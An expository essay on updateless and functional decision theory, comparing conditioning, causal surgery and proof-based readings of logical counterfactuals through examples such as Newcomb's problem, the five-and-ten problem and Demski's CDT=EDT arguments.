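Dai asked for a problem that UDT1 could not handle because it lacked a causal graph. Yudkowsky did not name one, but said he was splitting M into a part that invents the graph, which was "still magic", and a part that works out what follows from an output once the graph exists, for which Pearl had given the rules. He granted that an agent able to run the whole universe except itself as a program might not need a graph. Real agents are not so separate from their surroundings. A computer's transistors exert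 gravity on everything nearby, and the computer cannot know all their states before it has finished computing. Yudkowsky thought even a perfectly separate agent would have to stop itself from concluding that A6 must be better than A7. He said a similar method for logical uncertainty that did not involve causes would be very interesting.

Dai returned to the thread with a different answer after reading one of Pearl's papers. When predicting the consequences of choosing A6, Dai now *did* want to assume that A6 has a higher expected utility than A7. If a very similar agent is about to face the same decision, the prediction subroutine should expect that agent to choose A6 too. When the subroutine finishes, Dai wrote, the assumption "pops off the stack and goes away", as a program's temporary values do. The agent then applies its utility function to the predicted histories, and it never concludes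 that A6 is better in a way that could affect its choice.

The second answer is much closer to conditioning. The agent treats its supposed output as evidence of how S reasoned, and that as evidence of how similar programs will reason. Surgery cuts the connection between the output and the reasoning behind it, so a theory that uses surgery has to link the two agents by other arrows. Programs that are similar but not identical raise further difficulties. Unlike the first answer, the second also fits Dai's 2019 statement that UDT had used conditioning from the start.

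In Drescher's problem, the second answer works because "S calculated a higher expected utility for A6" and "A6 yields more" are different claims. The world program converts A6 into 6 whatever S calculated. M can therefore predict a history in which S rated A6 above A7 and then received 6, and the utility function is applied to that 6. Such a history contains an error by S, so the agent can condition on it only if it regards such errors as possible.

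Other commenters were not satisfied. One asked why an agent would bother to predict the consequences of A6 if it already "knows" that A6 has the highest expected utility. Dai asked whether this was anthropomorphizing the procedure, which has no step that would make it skip the prediction. Another commenter argued that an agent can simulate itself believing in A6 without believing in A6, just as you can simulate a piece of paper with "1+1=3" written on it without coming to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. Yudkowsky called this a possible approach, but said it would need a formal rule, of the kind Pearl's method has, for which inferences may pass from the simulation to the agent's own beliefs.

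### When the inference does harm

Dai's second answer is secure as long as the payoff depends only on the action. It is less secure if the agent's supposed reasons are evidence about something it cares about, such as whether a road is safe. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that crossing is worth 10 if the road is safe and −100 if it isn't, and that staying is worth 0. The agent gives the road a probability of 0.5 of being safe. It also thinks of itself as careful, and believes that its program crosses with probability 0.99 if the road is safe and 0.01 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem,

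P(safe | S crosses) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The two ways of supposing that S crosses then disagree about what to do:

Conditioning: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

Surgery: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

The conditioning agent crosses and the other does not. Clearing the stack does not help, because the assumption that S had good reason to cross has already raised the probability of the safe histories from 0.5 to 0.99, and the subroutine passes on those histories with the raised probabilities. The agent can then discard the assumption and still get 8.9.

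As in the smoking lesion problem, UDT1 has some protection against this even if M conditions. If the safe road and the unsafe road are in separate world programs of equal weight, and S gets the same input in both, crossing is worth half of 10 plus half of −100, which is again −45. The inference can do harm only if the uncertainty lies within a single world program. For example, the program might include a barrier that holds back the traffic if some distant digit of π is even, where the agent has not worked out the digit. M must then assign a probability to each way the program could run, and conditioning on "S crosses" can change those probabilities.

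The evidential reply is that an agent with accurate beliefs about its own program would not see its crossing as a sign of safety. The agent in the example crosses because its formula gives 8.9. The result is the same whether the digit is odd or even, so its program crosses every unsafe road of this kind, not 1% of them. If the agent knew this, it would put the probability of safety given crossing at 0.5, get −45 by conditioning, and stay. If its program instead worked out the digit before choosing, the agent would already know the digit, and its choice would give it no more information about the road. This is the tickle defense again, with the agent's knowledge of its own calculation in place of a felt urge.

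The reply is a good one for an agent that knows itself well, and it suggests how a less well-informed agent could improve. An agent that conditions will cross only while P(safe | S crosses) is above 10/11, about 0.91. If it met many such roads, each depending on a different digit, it would find that about half its crossings ended badly, and its estimate would soon fall below 10/11. But an agent that meets only one such road has no chance to learn this. Garrabrant's warning about agents that naively treat themselves as ideal reasoners applies here, since the agent errs by overrating its own carefulness. Under surgery, the expected value of crossing is −45 even for an agent with that false belief, provided its graph has no arrow from the output to the digit.

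Accurate self-knowledge also causes the difficulty that the Troll Bridge problem exploits. An agent that knows it will stay gives "S crosses" a probability at or near zero, so its probabilities conditional on crossing depend on odd scenarios in which it crosses anyway.

### The rule in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turned the counterfactual approach into a formula. An FDT agent has a probability distribution P that includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, a graph G of how the variables depend on one another, and an observation x. If V is the utility of the outcome, the rule is

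FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The expression on the left is the action the agent takes. Inside the brackets on the right, the same expression is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of its decision function. The operator "do" is Pearl's surgery. For each action a, the agent sets the variable to a, recomputes whatever depends on it, and calculates the expected utility.

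In the same notation, CDT is argmax_a E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). A CDT agent sets a physical act and conditions on its observation. An FDT agent sets the output of a function and uses its observation only to determine which output to set, much as UDT1 uses X.

In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives both options the same values as EDT, because the prediction depends on the decision function. The two methods can give different values when an act is evidence of something the decision depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she *had* taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would just have been poorer. This is a version of Drescher's problem that uses money, and conditioning again goes wrong only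 if the agent credits her choice with reasons she doesn't have.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which help it calculate but are not beliefs. An FDT agent can be almost sure that it will take one box and still work out what would happen if it took two. Dai had much the same idea with the stack. On both accounts the supposition is temporary, which is compatible with either conditioning or surgery. Conditioning and surgery differ in what the agent may infer from the supposition.

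The 2017 paper is less committed to surgery than its main formula suggests. What Yudkowsky and Soares really wanted was an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates P to a scenario where the sentence is true. They did not know how to define one, so they borrowed Pearl's operator and required that somebody supply the graph. In a footnote they mention another possibility, which some functional decision theorists hope to make work. If one could condition a distribution on logical facts, one could define an evidential version of FDT:

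FDT(P, x) = argmax_a E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

This is Dai's approach in their notation. They set it aside because they had no formal definition of conditional probability that worked with false logical sentences, such as the sentence that the function returns an action it does not in fact return.

The footnote supports Soares and Bensinger's claim that they meant to allow Dai's method. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger adds that the counterfactual version seemed easier to explain to academic philosophers, and that the paper had failed to make clear that the other version was allowed. Carlsmith had taken FDT to be roughly an updateless CDT. That reading is natural, since the paper's main text says that functional decision theorists "insist that conditionals are not counterfactuals". But if Soares and Bensinger are right about the intention, one cannot infer that UDT needs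 counterfactuals from their use in FDT, its best-known relative.

### Where the graph comes from

The road example also shows that the value of crossing under surgery depends on the graph. The agent's probabilities connect crossing with safety, but they fit a graph with the arrow in either direction. If the arrow runs from safety to the output, surgery on the output leaves the probability of safety at 0.5 and crossing is worth −45. If it runs from the output to safety, surgery raises the probability to 0.99 and crossing is worth 8.9, the same as under conditioning. A person can see that crossing a road doesn't alter a digit of π, but a theory of M has to explain how the agent knows this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the general question perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

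The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, considered this gap a serious fault. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood without explaining how to work out what would then be true. As far as he knows, nobody has a good model of supposing the impossible.

An agent that reasoned the way mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction would be no better off than with Stalnaker's conditionals. Mathematicians seem to suppose something impossible in these proofs, for instance that there is a largest prime, and derive an absurdity. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

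Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the rules of probability theory. When the agent supposes that its function returns something it doesn't, it presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. This is a problem, but conditioning has it too, since any agent with logical uncertainty already breaks the same rule of standard probability theory.

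It is also unclear what else would change if the function returned a different output. Existing accounts of subjunctive supposition deal with particular events at particular times, but "the function returns A in problem P" has no date or place. Suppose the function in fact returns B in problem P and B′ in another problem, P′. If it had returned A in P, would it still have returned B′ in P′? If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. A conditioning agent can answer the question from its own probabilities, which determine how strongly it connects the two outputs, but an agent that uses surgery can answer it only if the graph specifies how the outputs are connected.

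Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated some of this, arguing that the difficulty is technical because people already manage such reasoning well enough. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people have some idea how others' predictions of them depend on what they will do. But someone reasoning about an unproved conjecture does not yet know whether it is true, and conditioning handles that case too. The conjecture example therefore supports Dai's approach at least as well as theirs.

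The gap was still open six years later. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation. We can often imagine a logical intervention, such as every copy of an agent's source code compiling differently, but the paper offers no way to discover its effects from observation and experiment. It concludes that doing so would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

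In 2026 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, tried to work out what such a theory would involve, using Parfit's hitchhiker as a starting point. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an agent's act lies in the future, so the agent cannot already have observed it. In a logical graph, the agent can already have observed facts downstream of its algorithm's output. For example, "I am in the city" depends on whether the hitchhiker's algorithm pays, and a hitchhiker who has arrived knows that it is true. If the hitchhiker supposes that the algorithm refuses but still assumes "I am in the city", then refusing has no downside. To pay without a prior commitment, the agent has to forget what it has observed downstream of its output before it works out the consequences.

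Forgetting these observations is a separate step from cutting the output off from its reasons, which gives four possible theories:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the links from reasons to output | Ordinary EDT: refuses to pay | An evidential theory that pays |
| Cut the links from reasons to output | A counterfactual theory that refuses to pay | A counterfactual theory that pays |

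The contributor was unsure which of the two theories that recommend paying to prefer. Parfit's hitchhiker gives no reason to choose surgery over conditioning, since the agent pays under either one once it forgets the right things.

The contributor proposed building the graph by starting from the agent's probabilities for logical facts and checking which facts become independent once others are known. For instance, the displays of the two calculators become independent given the product of 123 and 456. The check requires probabilities from before the agent knows the facts. An earlier stage of a logical inductor, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, might provide these. Another suggestion was to count two facts as dependent if having a proof of one makes it easier to write a proof of the other. This would work even for facts the agent already knows.

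Independence does not always determine the direction of the arrows, as the two graphs for the road show. The contributor hopes that real graphs contain enough other variables to determine it. On the road, these might include other walkers who depend on the same digit. The full procedure still requires someone to draw part of the graph by intuition, and the contributor accepted that a proper formalization would have to remove this step.

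The same post gives a case in which cutting the links does make a difference. Early in life, before you have heard of updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money is not upstream of your death in the logical graph. If you condition on burning the money and keep the proof in mind, you are certain to live, so you burn it. If you cut the links, your death is just as likely whether or not you burn the money, so you keep it. The contributor was very uncertain whether their intuitions about such cases were evidential or counterfactual.

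## The view that the theory tracks logical implication

Dai wrote of the "logical consequences" of an output, and some readers took the phrase literally. On their reading, M deduces what follows from "S returns Y". In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described a UDT agent as choosing the decision that "logically implies the maximum sum of resulting utilities", with each universe weighted. Deduction needs no causal graph, and it covers programs that depend on S without calling it. But the "if" of formal logic is very weak, and it gives bad results when the agent supposes something false.

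### The probability of an implication

Vladimir Nesov turned this reading into a formula in a 2010 discussion with McAllister. Let B be a program representing one way the agent might behave, and E a possible history of the world. For Nesov, M is the probability of the statement "if the agent behaves like B, the world runs like E". Later in the discussion, he added that an agent making a single choice could use a narrower statement that specifies only what it does in its present situation. M is then the probability of "A implies E", where A is short for "S(X) = Y".

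In ordinary logic, "A implies E" is false only if A is true and E is false. If A is false, the implication is true whatever E is. Its probability is therefore

P(A implies E) = 1 − P(A and not E) = 1 − P(A) + P(A and E)

A conditional probability ignores the cases where A is false, whereas this formula counts all of them in favor of E. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 0.1 chance of returning Y, and that one of two histories, E1 and E2, must occur:

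| | E1 | E2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(E given A) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| P(A and E) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| P(A implies E) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.9 |

McAllister's rule for M requires the numbers for each output to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.9. With n possible histories the sum is n − (n − 1)P(A), which equals 1 only if the agent is certain to return Y or there is only one history. The sum is too large because both implications are true whenever A is false, so they do not exclude each other even though the histories do. A commenter under cousin_it's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) overlooked this. The commenter proposed that an agent look up the probability of each implication from an act to a utility, and argued that these probabilities add because the utilities exclude each other.

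Dividing by 1.9 makes the numbers sum to 1, but the results, about 0.48 and 0.52, lose most of what the agent believed about the two histories. This can change its choice. Suppose E1 is worth 100 and E2 is worth 0, and the agent has one other output, Z, which it expects to return with probability 0.9 and which leads to E1 with conditional probability 0.4. Under conditioning, Y is worth 20 and Z is worth 40, so the agent returns Z. With rescaled implications, Y is worth about 48 and Z about 42, so it returns Y.

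The distortion is worst for outputs the agent hardly expects to return. As P(A) approaches zero, the probability of every implication from A approaches 1. After rescaling, every history is about equally likely, so the agent values the output at roughly the unweighted average of all the listed utilities. An output is often unlikely because it is terrible, and this method would still give it roughly that average value.

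Nesov probably didn't intend this. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Nesov described M as estimating how plausible a history is "under the condition that the agent produces given output", which sounds like a conditional probability. Nesov also pointed out that an output the program does not return implies anything, and suggested that the probabilities might come from a search for proofs that can make unproved assumptions, with each assumption reducing the weight of the result. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* described a scheme of this kind, in which the agent looks for proofs that an assumption and an act together imply a utility, and gives more weight to shorter assumptions. cousin_it noticed that the assumption could be "false", which is short and implies every utility. Another commenter suggested using a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything,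 but nobody in the thread developed the idea.

### An agent that looks for proofs

cousin_it's own version does without probabilities. The world is a program, world(), which calls another program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", and then performs the act with the highest u it has found.

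In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from the code of world() alone that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box. The method also works if the predictor runs a differently written program, perhaps Omega_Predict, as long as the agent can prove that this program always returns what agent() returns.

The agent takes one box, so "agent() takes both boxes" is false and implies every utility. Yet the agent does not find a proof that taking both boxes implies a billion dollars. To see why, suppose it could prove two different utilities for the same act. It could then prove that it does not perform that act, and hence that the act implies any utility, including one higher than every other. It would therefore choose the act it had proved it would not choose, and its axioms would be inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, and the length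 limit leaves room for these extra steps, the agent finds only one utility for each act.

The argument guarantees that the agent gets the utility it has proved for the act it chooses, because performing the act makes the implication's antecedent true. As a commenter noted, the argument gives no such guarantee for the rejected act. "If the agent had taken both boxes, it would have received $1,000" has no clear meaning here, except that the agent found a proof of the corresponding implication.

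Often an agent cannot prove that an act yields any single utility. In one of cousin_it's examples, the first act pays $5 and the second pays $10, and either act pays another $1 if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent. Nesov replied that the agent can still prove that the first act yields 5 or 6 and the second yields 10 or 11, and choose the second. Another commenter changed the payoffs so that the first act pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about which problems computers can solve efficiently. The second pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves that P = NP. The first act then yields 5 or 11 and the second yields 10 or 15, so the second seems better. But someone who confidently expects a proof that P ≠ NP should take the first and get $11 instead of $10. An agent that uses only proved implications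 cannot represent that expectation, so it needs some way to reintroduce probabilities.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

The protection against false antecedents also depends on how the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains what can go wrong with the simplest possible choice, between an act worth 5 and an act worth 10. Suppose the agent stops looking at an act once it has proved some utility for it, and knows the order in which it searches. It can then reason as follows:

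1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes 5.
2. Then it also proves that the agent does not take 10.
3. Then it proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", because the antecedent is false.
4. If the agent finds that proof before the correct one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.

So Peano arithmetic proves that if it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent takes 5, and the agent does take 5.

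Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem and call a proof like the one in step 3 spurious. Every step in the reasoning is valid. "If the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true as an implication, because the agent doesn't take 10. The agent needs to know its search order to get from "a proof exists" to "I will find it first". If it could always take that step, it could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes 10, and its axioms would be inconsistent.

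A spurious proof can also come from outside the agent. In cousin_it's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof that some act is best, checks that it is valid, and performs the act. Act 1 yields 5, and another act would yield 10. The statement to prove is that act 1 yields 5 and any other act yields at most 5. If this statement has a proof, the agent receives it and performs act 1. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second, since the agent performs no other act. By Löb's theorem the statement is provable, so the agent gets 5. cousin_it concluded that it is not enough for M to produce only valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead an agent to almost any act. This can happen without anyone intending harm, since a module that tries the easiest proofs first may find the spurious proof if the correct proof for the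 better act requires a long calculation.

Using probabilities does not remove the problem if M still assigns them to implications. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a module that assigns 99% probability to "act 1 implies 1" and to "act 2 implies 5". The agent performs act 2 and both statements turn out to be true, so checking whether the implications are true cannot reveal that the module is bad. Conditioning does better here, because an agent that knows how the world program pays out and gives act 1 any positive probability expects 1,000 conditional on act 1.

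### Stopping the spurious proofs

The best-known repair is Nesov's "chicken rule", which cousin_it wrote up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before comparing acts, the agent checks whether its axioms prove that it will not perform one of them. If they do, it immediately performs that act. Any such proof would therefore have a false conclusion, so none exists if the axioms prove only truths. Each act then has at most one provable utility, by the same argument as before. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that the agent doesn't take 10 would make it take 10, so the reasoning that led to 5 no longer works.

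The agent in this model has an oracle that tells it whether a statement has a proof of any length, so it needs no arbitrary limit on its search. No real computer has such an oracle, but cousin_it wanted to define an optimal decision, not write a practical program. Benson-Tilsen objects that the rule makes the agent sabotage its self-knowledge, and is unsure whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

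Choosing the right search order can have the same effect. For agents that know their search order and test possible utilities one at a time, Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best act. The agent must first look for a proof that an act yields the highest utility possible. If it had proved that it would not perform some act, that act would then appear best, and the agent would choose either it or another with an equally good proof. The algorithm in Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* likewise goes through the outcomes from best to worst and performs the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering.

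This algorithm can fail when it evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always picks Low, where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably doesn't pick Med, "it picks Med" implies every outcome, including the one worth 3. If the algorithm evaluates Med before High, it wrongly returns Med as the best option. When an agent evaluates its own acts, a proof that it won't perform an act can make it perform that act. That can't happen here, because the program picks Low whatever the algorithm returns.

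Another suggestion in the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* was to reject an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent. cousin_it replied that changing the axioms could make some proofs longer than others, so the right choice would depend on details of the proof system that should not matter.

A provable implication can also be misleading when the agent cannot refute the antecedent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which act 2 pays 5, while act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent performs act 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 implies 10, and otherwise performs act 2. If the agent performs act 1, Peano arithmetic must prove that act 1 implies 10. It can also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent performs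 act 1 and gets 10. Since a payoff of 10 requires Peano arithmetic to be consistent, it has then proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so act 1 implies a payoff of 0.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves that act 1 implies 0. The agent therefore performs act 2 and gets 5. Intuitively, though, performing act 1 would not make arithmetic inconsistent, so the agent would have received 10. The chicken rule doesn't help, because Peano arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency to prove that the agent avoids act 1. Conditioning doesn't help either, because an agent that accepts the proof and gives act 1 a small positive probability must expect 0 conditional on act 1. The example, which has the same structure as Troll Bridge, therefore favors a counterfactual reading of M over both of the others.

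### Whether a proved implication is a conditional probability

After cousin_it recommended proof-based UDT as a rigorous version of the theory, Treutlein asked in the discussion of Ahmed's bet on the past whether the truth of "if a holds, then o holds" doesn't just mean that P(o | a) = 1. If so, a proof-based agent would be an EDT agent with an elaborate method for finding its conditional probabilities, at least when it knows the world's code and has unlimited powers of deduction.

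He is right if the agent has *proved* the implication, is certain of what it has proved, and still assigns positive probability to *a*. The agent then assigns zero probability to "*a* and not *o*", so its probability of *o* given *a* is one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has proved the two implications but has not yet chosen gets the same values by either method.

Truth alone isn't enough, however. If the agent is going to take one box, then "if it takes both, it gets nothing" is true, because the antecedent is false. But before the agent has settled its choice, it can be certain from the code that taking both yields $1,000, so its conditional probability of getting nothing is zero. Nor is it enough for the agent to be nearly certain of the implication. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

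P(o | a) = 1 − (1 − P(a implies o)) / P(a)

If the implication has probability 0.99 and the act has probability 0.5, the conditional probability is 0.98. If the act instead has probability 0.01, the conditional probability is zero. If the agent has proved that it will not perform the act, the conditional probability is undefined, although the act provably implies every outcome.

cousin_it replied that proof-based UDT includes probabilistic reasoning as a special case. As in Dai's treatment of the counterfactual mugging, one can write a deterministic program for each result of a coin toss, and build the fairness of the coin into the way the agent ranks pairs of outcomes. This deals with chance, but not so easily with calculations the agent has not finished. One could write separate programs for an even and an odd digit of π, but one would still have to decide how much weight to give each.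 If the unfinished calculation is a predictor's analysis of S, writing its result into each program would also cut the link between the prediction and S.

The researchers who studied proof-based UDT did not expect a probabilistic version to keep the implications. Soares and Fallenstein write that an agent maximizing expected utility would condition on the logical fact that its program returns a given act, instead of searching for implications. Benson-Tilsen describes Dai's original theory as using conditioning too, and uses proof search to study a simpler, purely logical version. Benson-Tilsen adds that in the probabilistic version, the problem of spurious proofs becomes the problem of conditioning on a statement with probability zero.

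## The view that the theory does not decide between the readings

An agent that conditions and an agent that uses surgery can both satisfy the definition of UDT1. In the earlier road example, a distant digit of π determines whether the traffic stops. Supposing that S crosses, a conditioning module gives the safe history a probability of 0.99 and the unsafe one 0.01, while a surgical module gives each 0.5. McAllister requires only that these numbers be non-negative and add up to one, which they do in both cases. The conditioning agent therefore crosses and the surgical agent stays, and the definition permits both.

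The definition excludes the raw probabilities of implications, which add up to more than one. Beyond that, people have filled the gap in different ways. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the formula for the first version as an expected utility conditional on the action, with the observations left out. Soares and Fallenstein tried graphical models and proof search instead. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger recalls that the name "UDT" had come to cover many different things, which was one reason the 2017 paper used a new name.

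Informal definitions have the same gap. If UDT means doing whatever you would have committed to earlier, you still need a rule of supposition to work out what would have followed from each commitment. A 2026 post that recasts UDT as a theory of commitment acknowledges this and treats the choice between evidential and causal rules as a separate issue.

This is a weak reason to think the question has no answer. A formula with a blank describes a family of theories, and Dai said which one the 2009 post was about. "UDT is evidential" can be true of Dai's theory and false of some agents that fit McAllister's definition.

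### Who writes the world program

Gary Drescher raised a different worry in a LessWrong discussion with Dai. Someone has to write the world program before M can use it, and Drescher suspected that the way they write it may already determine what depends on the agent's choice.

His example was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega puts $1 million in the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million in it. In Dai's program, P, Omega makes the forecast by examining S. Drescher proposed replacing P with two programs. In P1, Omega examines a program S1 and forecasts one-boxing, so the large box is full. In P2, Omega examines another program, S2, and forecasts two-boxing, so the large box is empty. Whichever of P1 and P2 describes the real world, the program Omega examines in it is the agent's own.

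Suppose S takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. The payoffs then depend on what S does when it sees the million:

| | S takes one box | S takes both |
|---|---|---|
| P | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| P1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| P2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With P, the agent should take one box. With P1 and P2, it should take both, because doing so gains $1,000 in P1 and changes nothing in P2. Yet the actual outcome is the same in both versions. If S in fact takes one box, P1 is the real world and the agent gets $1,000,000, and if S takes both, P2 is the real world and the agent gets $1,000. The versions differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else, which is what causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about in Newcomb's problem.

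Dai replied that an AI would start with all possible world programs and find the ones it is in by checking which of them call it with its actual input. In examples like this one, the input includes Omega's explanation of the set-up, which fits P as well as it fits P1 and P2, so the agent still can't tell which to use.

Another commenter argued that two faithful translations of a problem must agree for every output S might return, or else the problem is underspecified. On this view, a theory that gave different answers for equivalent programs would be seriously defective. Drescher answered that the physical set-up of the problem is fully specified, but the consequences of the outputs S does not return are missing, and a decision theory is supposed to provide them. He agreed that Dai had written the program correctly, but thought somebody still had to explain why it was correct.

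Conditioning is part of the explanation. Suppose the agent knows that S1 is a copy of S but hasn't worked out what either returns. Conditional on S taking both boxes, S1 takes both too, so Omega predicts this and leaves the large box empty. The payoff is $1,000 whether the program calls S or S1, because an agent that is certain two statements are equivalent gets the same result from conditioning on either. A module that replaces calls to S with a fixed output does not guarantee this, because it does not change calls to S1.

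The protection fails if the programmer has written Omega's forecasts into P1 and P2 as settled facts. Supposing that S takes both boxes then cannot change the forecast in P1. It cannot make P1 less probable either, because UDT1 gives each world program a fixed weight. The agent therefore takes both boxes even though M conditions. An ordinary EDT agent choosing before it looked at the boxes would take one, since it would treat two-boxing as evidence that it was in P2. So Drescher's objection still applies to Dai's theory in a narrower form. The programmer has to include the process by which Omega makes its forecast, not just the result.

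FDT has a similar gap. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full specification of the theory needs accounts of both algorithmic similarity and logical counterfactuals.

### When the act is no longer news

The claim that the two readings coincide for well-informed agents generalizes the tickle defense, on which a smoker who has noticed the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Write T for what the agent knows about its own reasons, and K for a fact that the act A does not influence. The defense assumes that

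P(K | A, T) = P(K | T)

Philosophers say that T "screens off" K from A. When this holds for every such K, conditioning on the act gives the same probabilities as intervening on it.

In mid-2017, Demski began to doubt that decision theory needs causality, and he collected his arguments in a sequence of posts called *CDT=EDT?*. He complained that people often give CDT a causal model and EDT a table of probabilities without checking that the model and the table describe the same problem. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, he gave both theories the same Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities attached. CDT cuts the arrows into the act and EDT does not, so they can disagree only if the act has a cause that the agent hasn't observed.

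Demski's agents choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act. His theorem makes three main assumptions about it:

1. Every act has at least some small probability ε, so that conditioning on it is always possible.
2. The agent knows which mixed strategy it is going to choose, and still wants to choose it. Demski calls this ratifiability.
3. Nothing except the mixed strategy directly affects the act. Demski calls this implementability.

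The known strategy then serves as T. It screens off the act from everything earlier, so EDT and CDT give the same expected utilities and allow the same strategies. Demski described the proof as a version of the tickle defense.

In Newcomb's problem, both theories therefore take two boxes. Suppose the agent knows that it takes both with probability 0.99, and Omega knows this too but cannot predict how the randomization will turn out. Let q be the probability that the million is there, given that strategy. The agent expects $1,000,000q conditional on taking one box and $1,000,000q + $1,000 conditional on taking both. The causal theory assigns the same values.

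If Omega *can* foresee the randomization, its forecast is correlated with the act in a way that the strategy doesn't explain, and the third assumption is false. Demski (writing as abramdemski, 2018) called this assumption the hardest to accept. Schwarz discusses a more direct argument for the same conclusion in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Some philosophers hold that people who are deliberating should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past, which would make even EDT take both boxes.

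Demski also gave a betting argument, outlined here with invented numbers. Suppose an agent expects an act to be worth 10 conditional on performing it, but 8 according to its counterfactual rule. Before deciding, it will pay almost 10 for a ticket that yields the act's payoff, with a refund if it does something else. While choosing the act, it will sell the ticket back for slightly more than 8. It then loses almost 2 whenever it performs the act. The expected loss is proportional to the probability of the act, so the argument is weaker for unlikely acts and does not apply to acts with probability zero.

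These arguments don't transfer easily to UDT. A commenter suggested that updateless CDT and EDT would be equivalent for an agent that could see its own internal state just before deciding, because nothing else would directly cause its output. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious, since nobody knows what a causal graph looks like when the uncertainty is about logic.

If the result does transfer, it counts against Dai's theory. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent should pay only if p − q is more than 0.01, where p and q here are the probabilities that Omega forecasts payment if S pays and if S refuses. If the agent knows its own tendencies, and Omega's forecast depends only on those tendencies, then p equals q. The evidential and counterfactual agents then both keep the $100, which defeats the purpose of the theory.

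Demski accepted the equivalent conclusion for Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, and thought such problems called for updateless reasoning and other tools rather than better counterfactuals. A UDT1 agent already does not update on its observations. But as Dai pointed out in a 2026 comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, it still updates on logical facts, including those it deduces about its own program.

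### Agents that do not know themselves

Demski also constructed a case in which self-ignorance makes the two theories diverge. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the rest value it at −1. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys them whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot chooses using its own utility function, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to that function, so a smoke-lover can learn that it is one only by inferring it from what it does.

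Under CDT, smoke-lovers smoke, because smoking doesn't attract the hunter. Under EDT, smoking is bad news if smoke-lovers do it more than other robots. Say that every robot experiments by smoking 1% of the time. Smoke-lovers then settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time, where

P(smoke-lover | smokes) − P(smoke-lover | abstains) ≈ 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

A 0.10 higher chance of destruction lowers expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robots have no earlier, less informed state to reason from.

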